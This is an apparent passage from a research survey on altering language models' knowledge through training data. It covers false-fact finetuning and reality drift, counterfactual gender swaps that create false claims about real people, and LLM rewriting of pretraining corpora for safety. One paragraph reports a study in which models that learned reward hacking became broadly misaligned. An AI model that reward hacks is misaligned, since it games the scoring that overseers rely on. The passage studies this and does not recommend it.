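Reality drift was much smaller in this test. After full SDF training on the false facts, Qwen gave made-up names an 18.5% chance of being real, compared with 59% after training on the AuditBench documents. The drift could be smaller because half of the training examples in this test were ordinary web documents or conversations, or because the false claims mostly concerned real people and places instead of an invented company.

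### Tags and a larger model

The document tag from Slocum and colleagues' recipe also reduced the drift. After SDF with tags, Qwen assigned made-up names a 28% chance of being real, compared with 59% without tags, and fictional names 26%, compared with 52%. The tags also lowered the behaviour score by 12.8 points, so less damage again came with a weaker effect.

Nutter and colleagues tried to recover the behaviour by multiplying the weight change by 1.5. For self-promotion, this raised the behaviour score from 53.2 to 82.8, but the gap between real and made-up names fell from 69.4 points to 19.4. Without a tag, at normal strength, the score was 60.5 and the gap 40.6 points. The tag seems to suppress the habit and the drift together. A strength between 1 and 1.5 that matched the original behaviour score would have made a fairer comparison.

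Another option might be to leave invented institutions out of the documents. Slocum and colleagues found that documents without them instill a claim equally well, but did not measure reality drift.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion weights, was the largest model Nutter and colleagues tested. SDF lowered its preference decisiveness from 67.7 to 56.8, a much smaller loss than in the other two models, and grafting brought it back to 63.4. Grafting also avoided 37% of the reality drift. These results do not establish that larger models are safer, because they come from a single training run on the animal-welfare documents, and Llama lost more decisiveness than the smaller Qwen.

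### Changing the data before post-training

Grafting approximates the effect of adding the documents before post-training, which a developer could do directly. Nutter and colleagues tried the direct approach with Qwen3-14B. They took the pretrained model and added a mid-training stage on the animal-welfare documents mixed with an equal amount of educational web text, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. A control model received only web text in mid-training. For comparison, they applied SDF or a graft to copies of the control.

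| Measure | Control | Documents before post-training | SDF after post-training | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed behaviour | 28.6 | 45.9 | 65.8 | 72.4 |
| Preference decisiveness | 17.6 | 16.3 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 81.8 | 91.8 | 2.5 | 64.5 |

A model can evidently accept an invented company as real with little effect on its judgments about what else exists. All three altered models gave Nexus and PRISM-4 a 94% to 95% chance of being real, but the one that saw the documents before post-training showed almost no reality drift. Its average for made-up names was 5 points above the control's, while SDF after post-training raised the average to 61% and grafting raised it to 50%.

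The order of training may not be the only cause of the difference. The mid-trained model had web text mixed in with its documents, while the SDF model trained on the documents alone and also showed the habit much less than the other two models. The post-training was small by commercial standards and included no reinforcement learning, which may be why even the control had weak preferences.

The researchers also tested OLMo-3-32B, whose developers released weights from every stage of training. They trained a separate weight change at each stage and added each one to the final assistant. Changes learned during or after post-training cut the gap between real and made-up names from 72.1 points to between 41.8 and 48.7, but the one learned before post-training left it at 69.5. They conclude that only this early change preserves coherence.

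Their appendix weakens that conclusion. In written replies, the assistant with the early change never treated Nexus or PRISM-4 as real, whereas the final assistant did so 90% of the time after SDF. The early change may have done little damage because it had not implanted the belief. The behaviour score rose in both cases, so the early change had some effect, but these results are poor evidence that a model can take on the belief without the damage.

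These experiments suggest that a developer who wants to change what a model knows should alter the data before post-training. Post-training may then restore the line between real and made-up things without removing the new claim. But the experiments measure effects on things unrelated to the claim. A model that rejects Orrenhaus Labs and Harry Potter as real might still contradict itself by placing the Louvre both in Rome and beside the Seine.

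An early change can also fail in a way that is hard to notice. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added documents before post-training that described reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. They wanted to keep models that later learned to reward hack from becoming broadly misaligned. The models spoke well of reward hacking but still became strongly misaligned after learning to do it. The documents had predictable effects when they created a new association and unpredictable ones when they had to override an old one. A museum in the wrong city would have to override an old association, unlike Nexus Research, which is a new one.

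### Whether falsehood is the cause

Any narrow training might make a model less reliable about what is true, so none of these results shows that the falsity of the documents is the cause. An experiment published on the forum LessWrong compared training on false documents with training on other kinds of text.

The experimenter trained Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights on documents supporting one of three false claims. The claims were the incorrect cake-baking advice that Slocum and colleagues also used, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location. Truth probes then scored 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China". The table shows the average probability for the true statements minus the average for the false ones.

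| Training data | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| False baking advice | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| New dwarf planet | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics that depends on location | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Neutral dialogues | – | 0.88 |
| Truthful assistant conversations | – | 0.89 |
| Ordinary mathematics | – | 0.75 |

False documents reduced the difference in the larger model by 0.15 on average, while the two sets of conversations left it unchanged. The experimenter concludes that exposure to falsehood specifically makes true and false statements harder to separate. But ordinary mathematical text reduced the difference by 0.13, more than the baking advice did. The experimenter suggests that the shift in subject could be responsible, since mathematical text is unlike the probe's simple sentences. A shift in subject could also explain the effect of thousands of documents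 about cakes.

In the larger model, almost all of the loss came from true statements, whose average fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83, while false statements stayed below 0.05. In Nutter and colleagues' probes, scores for real things had also fallen more than scores for made-up things rose.

For each claim, the experimenter also wrote 20 statements that the claim should make more likely, along with their negations. For the dwarf planet, one statement was that schools had updated their science curricula. The next table gives the average probability from the probes before and after training. The last column adds the averages for the related statements and their negations, which would total 1 for a coherent model.

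| Model and claim | Implanted claim | Related statements | Their negations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, baking | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.88 → 1.09 |
| 3 billion, planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 1.20 → 1.25 |
| 3 billion, mathematics | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 | 1.23 → 1.11 |
| 8 billion, baking | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 | 0.87 → 0.80 |
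| 8 billion, planet | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 | 0.97 → 0.88 |
| 8 billion, mathematics | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 | 0.98 → 0.88 |

The change spread to related statements in all three tests of the smaller model but in only one test of the larger. The smaller model's scores for unrelated control statements, such as one about how long sloths can hold their breath, also changed, while the larger model's mostly did not. In these tests, wider spread came with more damage to unrelated knowledge, roughly as Qin and colleagues' account of shared gradients would predict.

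The larger model became less coherent in all three tests, as its totals moved further below 1. Its probes became less likely to classify anything as true, including the simple facts in the first table. If the model had started accepting both a statement and its negation, the totals would have risen above 1. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were 20 statements of each kind and the totals came from probes instead of stated probabilities.

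### Repeating a falsehood in continued pretraining

Developers often update a model through continued pretraining, which trains it on new text in the same form as the original corpus. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, asked what happens when part of that text repeats errors. They wrote true and false versions of 52 well-established facts in several styles, from news reports to forum posts. In the false versions, the fastest animal is the tiger and hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights on mixtures of the true and false versions.

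The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the texts were false, 27% to 33% of the time when half were false, and more than 55% of the time when 90% or more were false. The share of replies that matched neither answer stayed at roughly 25% to 35%, so the false answer mostly replaced the true one without making the models more hesitant. The change was often sudden, after a long stretch of stability. Krestnikov's models also followed the majority version, but the models here had learned the true answers in pretraining, which probably explains why an even split still favoured the truth.

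Churina and colleagues restored the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases by copying activations from the original model into the altered one, mostly in late layers. This shows where the model changed, but not whether the altered model still held the old fact, because the restored information came from the original model. Pham and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on that question.

Training on false texts also affected unrelated abilities. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests predicting what happens next in everyday situations, fell sharply in every condition with false texts. Continued pretraining on true texts alone caused a much smaller drop, which is the best evidence in this group of studies that falsehood itself does harm. However, the sharp drop appeared even when only 10% of the texts were false and few answers had switched, so those switches are very unlikely to have caused it.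 Scores on a formal logic test rose in the 7-billion-weight model, which a loss of world knowledge would not easily explain.

Training also seems to have damaged the models' ability to explain their answers. Early in training, a model that gave a false atomic number for helium explained it by saying that helium has four protons, which is wrong but consistent with its answer. After more than 1,000 steps, it still gave such false answers, but its explanations broke down into fragments and repeated phrases. The training texts consisted entirely of statements about a few dozen facts, so the models got little training on any other kind of writing.

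### Traces that appear on any text

Finetuning a model on a narrow subject changes its activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 ordinary web texts before and after finetuning. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens, then added this average to the finetuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. With the average added, a model trained on the false baking advice began to describe a method for baking cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

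The researchers gave these results to a GPT-5 agent that did not know what the models had learned. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 models, 20 of which had undergone SDF. An agent that could only ask each model 50 questions identified it for 39%.

Minder and colleagues believe the trace is a form of overfitting. The training documents all share a subject, so a model can predict them slightly better by always shifting its activations towards that subject. When the researchers removed this shift, all three models they tested became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Reality drift could arise in the same way if a model permanently shifts towards documents in which unfamiliar companies exist. This is a conjecture, because the study did not measure beliefs about unrelated things.

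If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should reduce the traces. Adding one web document for every ten synthetic ones weakened them considerably, and with equal numbers the agent could no longer reliably name the subject. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, the added text also weakened the false belief. Broad training, such as that used to produce a chat assistant, left little or no trace, which again suggests that the traces come from the documents' narrowness more than their falsehood. A direct test would train two copies of a model on equally narrow documents, one set about an invented company and the other about a real company that the model had never encountered.

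## Swapping words to make counterfactual training examples

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds altered copies of training examples to the training data. Developers mostly use it to weaken stereotypes or to stop a model from relying on misleading clues, and they rarely intend to change a fact. But a program that swaps "he" and "she" throughout a corpus will also produce some false sentences, and the model will be trained on these as well as the true originals.

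### Swapping gendered words

To swap the genders in "The doctor told her that he had read her notes," a program looks up each gendered word in a list of pairs and replaces it with its partner, which gives "The doctor told him that she had read his notes." The first "her" becomes "him" and the second becomes "his", so the program also has to work out each word's grammatical role. Both sentences then go into the training data. The swap is harmless here because the doctor and the patient are unnamed, so neither version makes a false claim about a real person.

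Suppose 80 of 100 sentences about doctors use "he" and 20 use "she". The swapped copies reverse these numbers, so the augmented data contain 100 of each. The split is even whatever the original numbers were, so training no longer makes "he" the likelier next word after "The doctor said".

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, tested this on coreference resolution, the task of finding which words in a text refer to the same person. They measured how much more strongly a system linked an occupation o to "he" than to "she":

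bias(o) = average of [s(o, "he") − s(o, "she")],

where s is the system's score for the link and the average covers pairs of sentences that differ only in gender. They then averaged the size of this bias over many occupations. In a system trained on 2,408 documents, CDA reduced the bias from 3.00 to 1.03, while accuracy on ordinary text barely changed, from 67.2 to 67.4. The training data and the bias test used the same kind of swap, so this was a favourable test for the method.

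Other languages require more changes per sentence. In Spanish, "el médico cansado" (the tired doctor) becomes "la médica cansada", which changes the article, noun and adjective. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) points out that a program must find and update every word that refers to each gendered person. According to *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), Zmigrod and colleagues developed a method in 2019 that switches these endings between masculine and feminine.

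### When a swap changes a fact

The same procedure can have quite different effects on other sentences.

| Original | After the swap | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor said he was late | The doctor said she was late | No known fact changes |
| Queen Elizabeth opened the hospital | King Elizabeth opened the hospital | False claim about a real person |
| She is pregnant with her second child | He is pregnant with his second child | Rare case becomes as common as the usual one |
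| Ana inherited the farm from her father | Ana inherited the farm from his mother | Conflicts with any other sentence that says the farm belonged to Ana's father |

A stereotype about doctors is a tendency for certain words to appear together, so weakening it does not make any claim about a particular doctor false. But Elizabeth's gender is a fact about one person, so a model that accepts both versions of the sentence has contradictory knowledge about her.

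Some cases fall in between. Most nurses are women, but a model that uses "he" and "she" equally often for unnamed nurses does not contradict that statistic, because it is only choosing a pronoun for someone whose gender is unknown. Pregnancy is a harder case. Some transgender men become pregnant, so a swapped sentence can be true. But if 98 of 100 sentences about pregnant people originally used "she", full augmentation produces 100 sentences with each pronoun, which greatly overstates how often men are pregnant. The same arithmetic applies to doctors, so word counts alone cannot distinguish a stereotype from a fact.

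Lu and colleagues did not swap gendered words that referred to a named person. *It's All in the Name* (2019) explains that this rule keeps a text about Elizabeth from calling her "he" and "king". Applying the rule requires knowing which words refer to whom. Human labels supplied this information in the coreference data, but software would have to predict it in a web corpus. The rule also doesn't prevent errors about unnamed pregnant people, since the words for them are still swapped, and it leaves stereotypes in place wherever the text gives names.

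*It's All in the Name* proposes swapping names as well. If Tom becomes Anna in a story, the pronouns can change with the name and the text still makes sense. This works well for invented people, but for a famous person it produces a different error, such as crediting Marie Curie's discoveries to a Mark Curie.

The same method also replaces some examples with their swapped versions instead of keeping both. This avoids having both a true and a false copy of the same sentence, but a person who appears in many documents can still be described as a man in some and a woman in others.

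*Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (2023) instead removes gender by replacing gendered words with neutral ones such as "person". This never states the opposite of the truth, but it can remove information that matters. The paper gives "She needs a gynecologist" as a sentence in which gender is important.

### Queen Victoria becomes King Victor

In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to do the rewriting. They first had 524 crowdworkers help produce 98,583 rewrites that changed a person's gender, race or age. Their model handled grammar better than tools based on word lists, one of which turned "her friends cheek" into "him friends cheek".

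The rewrites were more grammatical but could still be false. One passage explains that social convention required Queen Victoria, as an unmarried young woman, to live with her mother. The model changed her into King Victor and changed the pronouns to match, but kept Buckingham Palace, Lord Melbourne and the future husband, Albert. The new passage therefore states that convention required an unmarried young king to live with his mother. The original gave her gender as part of the reason, so the rewrite changed a claim about Victorian society as well as one about the queen.

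Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method invents versions of real people, and they advise against using it where facts matter, such as in training misinformation detectors. They suggest adding entity linking, which matches names in a text to entries in a database, so that the rewriting model can leave known people unchanged. Obscure people who, unlike Queen Victoria, have no entry could still be altered.

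One pretraining corpus was rewritten in passages of 256 tokens, and the word to change in each was chosen at random. A long biography could therefore call its subject Victoria in one passage and Victor in the next. A rewrite can keep each passage consistent and still introduce contradictions across the corpus.

### Effects on bias and general performance

Qian and colleagues pretrained two copies of RoBERTa, a model that predicts missing words, on 16 gigabytes of text. They trained one on the original text and the other, FairBERTa, on the rewritten version. Of the tests for associations between groups and attributes, 53.5% found a statistically significant bias in the original model and 40.0% found one in FairBERTa. But on CrowS-Pairs, which compares a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, FairBERTa favoured age stereotypes 63.2% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the original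 model. An unbiased model would score 50%. Both models averaged about 83.3 on six language-understanding tasks, which suggests that the rewriting did not harm general ability. These tasks don't test factual knowledge, such as who Queen Victoria was, so they don't show whether the rewriting affected it.

Swapping pronouns also affects larger models. *Pythia* (2023) reran the last 7% of pretraining for four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, after replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. Measured bias fell in all four, and the largest model switched from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. The experiment changed pronouns in only one direction, so it created a new imbalance instead of an even split.

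In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change, swapping pronouns only in documents that mentioned chosen professions. They conclude that current methods for finding the relevant documents do not fully explain a model's biases. A developer who rewrites only the documents that name a profession may therefore miss other text that teaches the model to associate the profession with a gender.

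CDA can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary language. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, compared plain word swapping with a version where Llama-3-8B-Instruct rephrased each swapped sentence and added context. They removed the 30% of rewrites that were most ambiguous to the model they were training. The table covers GPT-2 and BERT, an older Google model that predicts missing words. The first score is the percentage of cases where the model preferred a stereotyped completion (50 is ideal), and the second is how often it preferred a meaningful completion to a meaningless one.

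| Model and training | Stereotyped completion preferred | Meaningful completion preferred |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 59.95 | 79.87 |
| BERT, plain CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 |
| BERT, CDA with context | 57.75 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, plain CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, CDA with context | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Plain CDA barely reduced BERT's bias on this test and lowered its language ability score by more than 11 points. Adding context recovered most of that loss, and the researchers report the same pattern in three other models, including Llama-3.2-1B. They attribute the recovery to more natural and varied text. They may be right, but the added context could also contain invented details, and they suggest fact-checking as a future improvement. The tests give higher scores for plausible sentences, so a false sentence that reads fluently would not lower the score.

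Repetition is a likely cause of the loss of ability, which may not come from the swaps at all. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models from scratch on a corpus of about 100 million words. CDA made the corpus 59% larger. As a control, they duplicated the same number of random sentences unchanged. The control lowered performance as much as CDA did but reduced bias only slightly, so the reduction in bias under CDA came from the swaps themselves.

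### Edits that flip a label

The second main use of CDA is to teach a classifier which words matter. In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues asked people to make the smallest edit that would change an example's correct label. For instance, "A gripping film with a fine score" has a positive label, and "A dull film with a fine score" has a negative one. Gender swapping works the other way round:

gender swap: (x, y) → (x′, y); label flip: (x, y) → (x′, y′),

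where x is the text, y is the label and a prime marks a change. A gender swap keeps the label, so the model learns to ignore gender. A label flip teaches the model that the edited words determine the answer.

Flipping labels can make the unedited words less informative. Suppose 100 reviews mention "a fine score" and 90 of them are positive. If people write a label-flipped copy of each review but never change that phrase, the data contain 100 positive and 100 negative reviews that mention it, so the phrase no longer predicts the label. This loses useful evidence, though it would be an improvement if the phrase were an accidental clue, such as the name of a film studio.

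In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), Joshi and He found that narrow edits can teach a model to rely on the features people happened to change and to ignore other useful ones. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had earlier tested edited examples on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It found that they helped on new kinds of text, but no more than a similar number of ordinary examples, and that they could make models less robust on deliberately difficult examples.

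One response is to make the edits more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) generated freer rewrites of film reviews, which beat the crowdsourced minimal edits on most tests with reviews from other sources. Human edits still worked better when the test examples were also human edits. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that earlier studies had found worse performance on the kind of data a model was trained on, but it reports gains from adding 20,892 altered examples of images and captions, so worse performance is not inevitable.

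More varied edits also change more of the text. *iFlip* (2026), which uses feedback from a language model to improve each edit over several rounds, reports that more reliable label flips inevitably involve more changes. Extra changes are usually harmless in a film review, but each one could introduce a falsehood into a factual document, so using more varied edits to fix narrow ones may increase the risk to a model's knowledge.

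Developers also use counterfactual examples to train reward models, which score answers during post-training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) addressed five stylistic biases in these models. The researchers added an unwanted feature to the worse of two answers and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better one. This reduced all five biases, especially the preferences for jargon and vagueness. These edits mostly change how an answer is written, so they should pose less risk to factual knowledge than changing who a sentence is about.

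Qian and colleagues measured robustness to changes in gender, race and age. They finetuned RoBERTa on several standard language tasks, using either the original examples or rewritten ones with the same labels. They then rewrote the test examples and counted how often the model's answer changed. Across five tasks, the average share of changed answers was 4.66% after training on the original examples and 3.23% after training on the rewritten ones. Average accuracy on the original test examples, across six tasks, fell from 84.3 to 83.9. Changed answers fell from 7.60% to 3.22% on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, but rose from 4.03% to 6.45% on a small inference test. The same rewriting model changed both the training and test examples, so the gain may be smaller for changes that people make.

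### Damage to factual knowledge

Researchers have measured factual knowledge after CDA, but not in a way that isolates the effect of false swaps. In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) trained BERT and GPT-2 on both original and gender-swapped Wikipedia text, then tested the models on four sets of facts. The table shows the percentage of first answers that were correct. "Small modules" means they trained only a few added weights and kept the original model fixed.

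| Model and set of facts | Before CDA | All weights trained | Small modules trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Google-RE | 9.25 | 7.47 | 8.51 |
| BERT, T-REx | 29.48 | 26.93 | 26.92 |
| BERT, ConceptNet | 15.11 | 14.89 | 14.75 |
| BERT, SQuAD | 13.11 | 14.43 | 11.80 |
| GPT-2, Google-RE | 1.51 | 3.40 | 2.49 |
| GPT-2, T-REx | 9.36 | 7.76 | 9.35 |
| GPT-2, ConceptNet | 5.91 | 4.87 | 5.79 |
| GPT-2, SQuAD | 3.15 | 1.75 | 2.10 |

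BERT lost some accuracy on most question sets. Google-RE has questions about people's births and deaths. When all of BERT's weights were trained, the share of these questions with the correct answer among its top ten fell from 28.7% to 21.4%. Swapped words in biographies could have contributed, because the procedure made no exception for named people. But GPT-2 improved on the same questions, and Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that more training on Wikipedia can add facts. Separating these effects would require a model trained on the same text without the swaps. Training all of GPT-2's weights also raised its perplexity from 29.7 to 81.8, while training only small modules raised it to 35.3, so part of the damage depends on the training method.

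Most of these questions also have nothing to do with gender. Changing "he" to "she" in a biography doesn't change the person's birthplace, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still be inconsistent about whether Victoria was a queen or a king.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested facts that swapping is more likely to disturb, such as "My mom gives birth to me" and the claim that females tend to live longer. After CDA for gender bias, BERT gave the same answer as before on 75.0% of these facts and GPT-2 on 67.9%. This is the most direct evidence that CDA can change factual knowledge along with stereotypes.

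The score counts unchanged answers rather than correct ones, so a model also loses points for correcting an earlier mistake. Most of the reported gender scores are multiples of 1/48 for BERT and 1/28 for GPT-2, which suggests that the test had only a few dozen facts. Methods that don't swap words did about as badly. For example, one that removes gender information from BERT's activations left 66.7% of answers unchanged.

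Chen and colleagues also report that BERT's average on a set of language tasks fell from 79.2 to 62.8 after CDA. However, four of the nine scores in that average are identical to those of a model trained with a different method, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The drop is more likely to come from failed finetuning runs than from the swapped words, especially since FairBERTa showed no such loss.

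Developers can partly separate stereotypes from facts by targeting each stereotype individually. Chen and colleagues added a small network to BERT and trained it to equalise particular biased claims while keeping other predictions the same. The share of stereotyped completions fell from 60.3% to 51.2%, close to the ideal of 50%, and 95.8% of the answers about facts stayed the same. On Llama-2-7B, only 78.6% of those answers stayed the same. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) also adapt the model itself to reduce stereotypes while preserving factual information about gender. Both methods need some way to tell stereotypes from facts, which a list of word pairs does not provide.

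None of these experiments tested whether CDA leaves a model with contradictory knowledge about the same person, but the way the data are made suggests it might. When Krestnikov consistently replaced names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, small models showed no preference for the originals, so equal numbers of true and swapped biographies might also leave a model with no preference for the true version. For a well-known person, the many documents outside the augmented data would probably lead the model to favor the true version. The risk should be greater for people who appear in only a few documents. To test this, researchers could train one model on swapped biographies and another on the same number of unswapped copies, then ask both about each person's gender, title and family in separate questions.

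## Rewriting a web corpus with a language model before pretraining

Corpus rewriting can replace whole passages, whereas swapping gendered words changes a few tokens in a sentence. Developers rewrite web text mostly because good text is scarce and much of the web is badly written. If a rewrite changes a fact by accident and the original page stays in the corpus, the next model trains on both versions.

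### Rephrasing that should keep the facts

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B paraphrase passages from C4, a large public collection of web text. They tried four styles, including the English of Wikipedia and a series of questions and answers. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model often lost information when it rephrased longer ones. Models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on equal amounts of original and rephrased text, averaged 49.4% on eight general tests, against 47.4% for a model trained on the originals alone. Doubling the amount of original text instead made no difference.

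To check that rewriting preserved the meaning, the researchers turned passages from a sample of 1,000 into vectors and measured how similar each rewrite was to its original. The rewrites were closer to their originals than two random passages were to each other. This check would catch a rewrite that changed the subject, but it would probably miss one that moved the Louvre to Rome, because that rewrite would still be about the Louvre and share nearly every word with the original.

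Maini and colleagues write that rephrasing cannot add new knowledge, but one of their results suggests that it might. Training on rephrased text alone, instead of the original text, raised the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 34.1% to 44.0%. They suggest that Mistral corrected misconceptions as it paraphrased. That would fit the drop to 40.6% when the originals were added back, since the corpus would then state some misconceptions in one document and correct them in another. But the style of the rewrites is a more likely cause of most of the gain. In a smaller comparison, question-and-answer rewrites scored 43.0% and Wikipedia-style rewrites 36.3%, although the same model wrote both and should have corrected the same errors.

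*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model with one trillion weights, describes a more elaborate procedure. The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI split long documents into pieces, had a model rewrite the pieces in order with the surrounding context preserved, and joined the results. The context should help prevent errors such as a person's name or title changing halfway through a biography. The team also compared the meaning of each rewrite with its source before training.

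They tested the method on an early version of the model with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% of the questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewrites. The rewrites must have kept most of the facts, since the model could hardly have learned more correct answers from text that had lost them. They could still contain occasional errors, and the team lists factual accuracy and hallucination among the unsolved problems of rewriting at scale.

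### Counting what survives

In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) measured more directly whether facts survive rewriting, by checking whether each key point in 30,000 documents was supported, omitted or contradicted in the rewrite. Their rewriting model omitted up to 92% fewer key points than earlier methods that relied on prompting. It preserved 95% of the key points, so about one in 20 was still omitted or contradicted.

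They trained this small rewriting model by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = 3(Q(x′) − Q(x)) + M + F + L,

where x is the original, x′ is the rewrite and Q is a quality score with a maximum of 5. M is 1 if a measure of similarity in meaning is at least 0.65, F is 1 if the format stays the same, and L is 1 if the rewrite is no more than 25% longer than the original. Each is 0 otherwise. Raising the quality score by one point therefore earns as much as meeting all three conditions. A rewrite that has passed the similarity threshold also earns nothing extra for getting the last detail right.

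Faithful rewrites made better training data. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, models with 400 million weights averaged 19.0 when trained on original text and 21.7 when half of their data came from the full method. Removing the three faithfulness terms lowered the average to 19.5. Lost facts may not explain the whole drop, because the rewriting model also produced longer texts and changed their format without the terms for length and format.

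Yu and Xiong's final corpus contains rewrites alongside the best originals. The originals of 63.5% of the rewrites were too poor to keep. The other 36.5% came from originals that stayed in the corpus, so a mistake in one of these rewrites would contradict a document that the model also sees.

A strong rewriter can add facts as well as lose them. ReWire, an earlier method that prompts a 70-billion-parameter model, produced slightly better scores on world knowledge in one comparison. Yu and Xiong suggest that the large model added its own knowledge to the text. If that knowledge is out of date, rewriting could insert it into documents that never mentioned it.

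### Rewriting unsafe text as a lesson

In *Safety Pretraining*, a later project, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote text to change what a model learns from it. They first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Two cheaper classifiers then scored the rest: Qwen 2.5-7B with the same instructions, and a small model finetuned on the scored sample. The researchers used the higher of the two scores, which catches more unsafe text but also flags some harmless text.

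The researchers kept pages that scored 0 and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite those that scored 1 to 3. A page can score 2 for giving mild medical advice without a disclaimer or for briefly mentioning political or religious beliefs, so the rewriting covers many ordinary subjects. For the worst pages, which scored 4 or 5, they instead generated conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They also turned these conversations into short moral lessons.

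The rewriting instructions specified formats such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a talk between parent and child, written for pupils of about 11 to 14. The model had to keep the ideas but explain why any sensitive one was dangerous, and every sentence had to be safe when read on its own. This last rule makes sense because Mayne and colleagues found that a model can learn a claim from a document that also denies it. The rewriting produced more than 100 billion tokens.

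The same rule can remove information. One original describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and says such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were connected to racism. The published part of the conversation leaves out the city, the year and the souvenir trade. This excerpt doesn't contradict the original, but a model would learn much less history from it. Rewrites made with early versions of the instructions lost even more, and the researchers revised the instructions until the rewrites kept more of the facts.

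The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights on several versions of the corpus, then gave each the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Every model then refused almost all such requests. Differences appeared after they finetuned the models on school maths problems, which weakened the refusals. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model then fulfilled, its average on nine ability tests, and its score on one of those tests, TriviaQA, which measures factual recall. All numbers are percentages. From the third row on, each row adds to the one above it.

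| Pretraining text | Harmful requests fulfilled | Average ability | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 | 42.8 | 35.2 |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 34.6 |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6 | 43.5 | 33.0 |
| Plus refusals | 25.1 | – | – |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0 | 42.9 | 33.3 |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten pages to the filtered text lowered the failure rate by 10.2 points, which left it only 5.2 points lower than with unfiltered text. Adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5 points, and adding moral lessons by another 5.1. The researchers describe the moral lessons as bringing the largest gain, but these figures show the smallest, partly because a measure added last has fewer failures left to prevent.

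The best published result, about 8%, also depends on two measures besides rewriting. The researchers inserted a special tag at random places in unsafe text during pretraining. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure called SafeBeam discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

General ability hardly changed, but the evidence that the rewrites preserved facts is weak. The researchers argue that training only on safe pages risks losing significant factual coverage and that rewriting avoids this. On TriviaQA, however, the model trained only on safe pages did better than the one also trained on the rewrites, though the differences are small and trivia questions may rarely concern the subjects of the rewritten pages. Counting key points, as Yu and Xiong did, would be a better test.

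### When to introduce the rewritten text

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when these measures began. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained on the rewritten pages and refusals from the start. Two others were trained on only safe pages for the first 20% and 60% of training, respectively, and a fourth was trained on only safe pages throughout.

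The best time to start depended on how the models generated their answers. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models both before and after post-training. The model trained only on safe pages was the least safe before post-training. After finetuning on maths, starting at around 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. Probes also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in models that started earlier.

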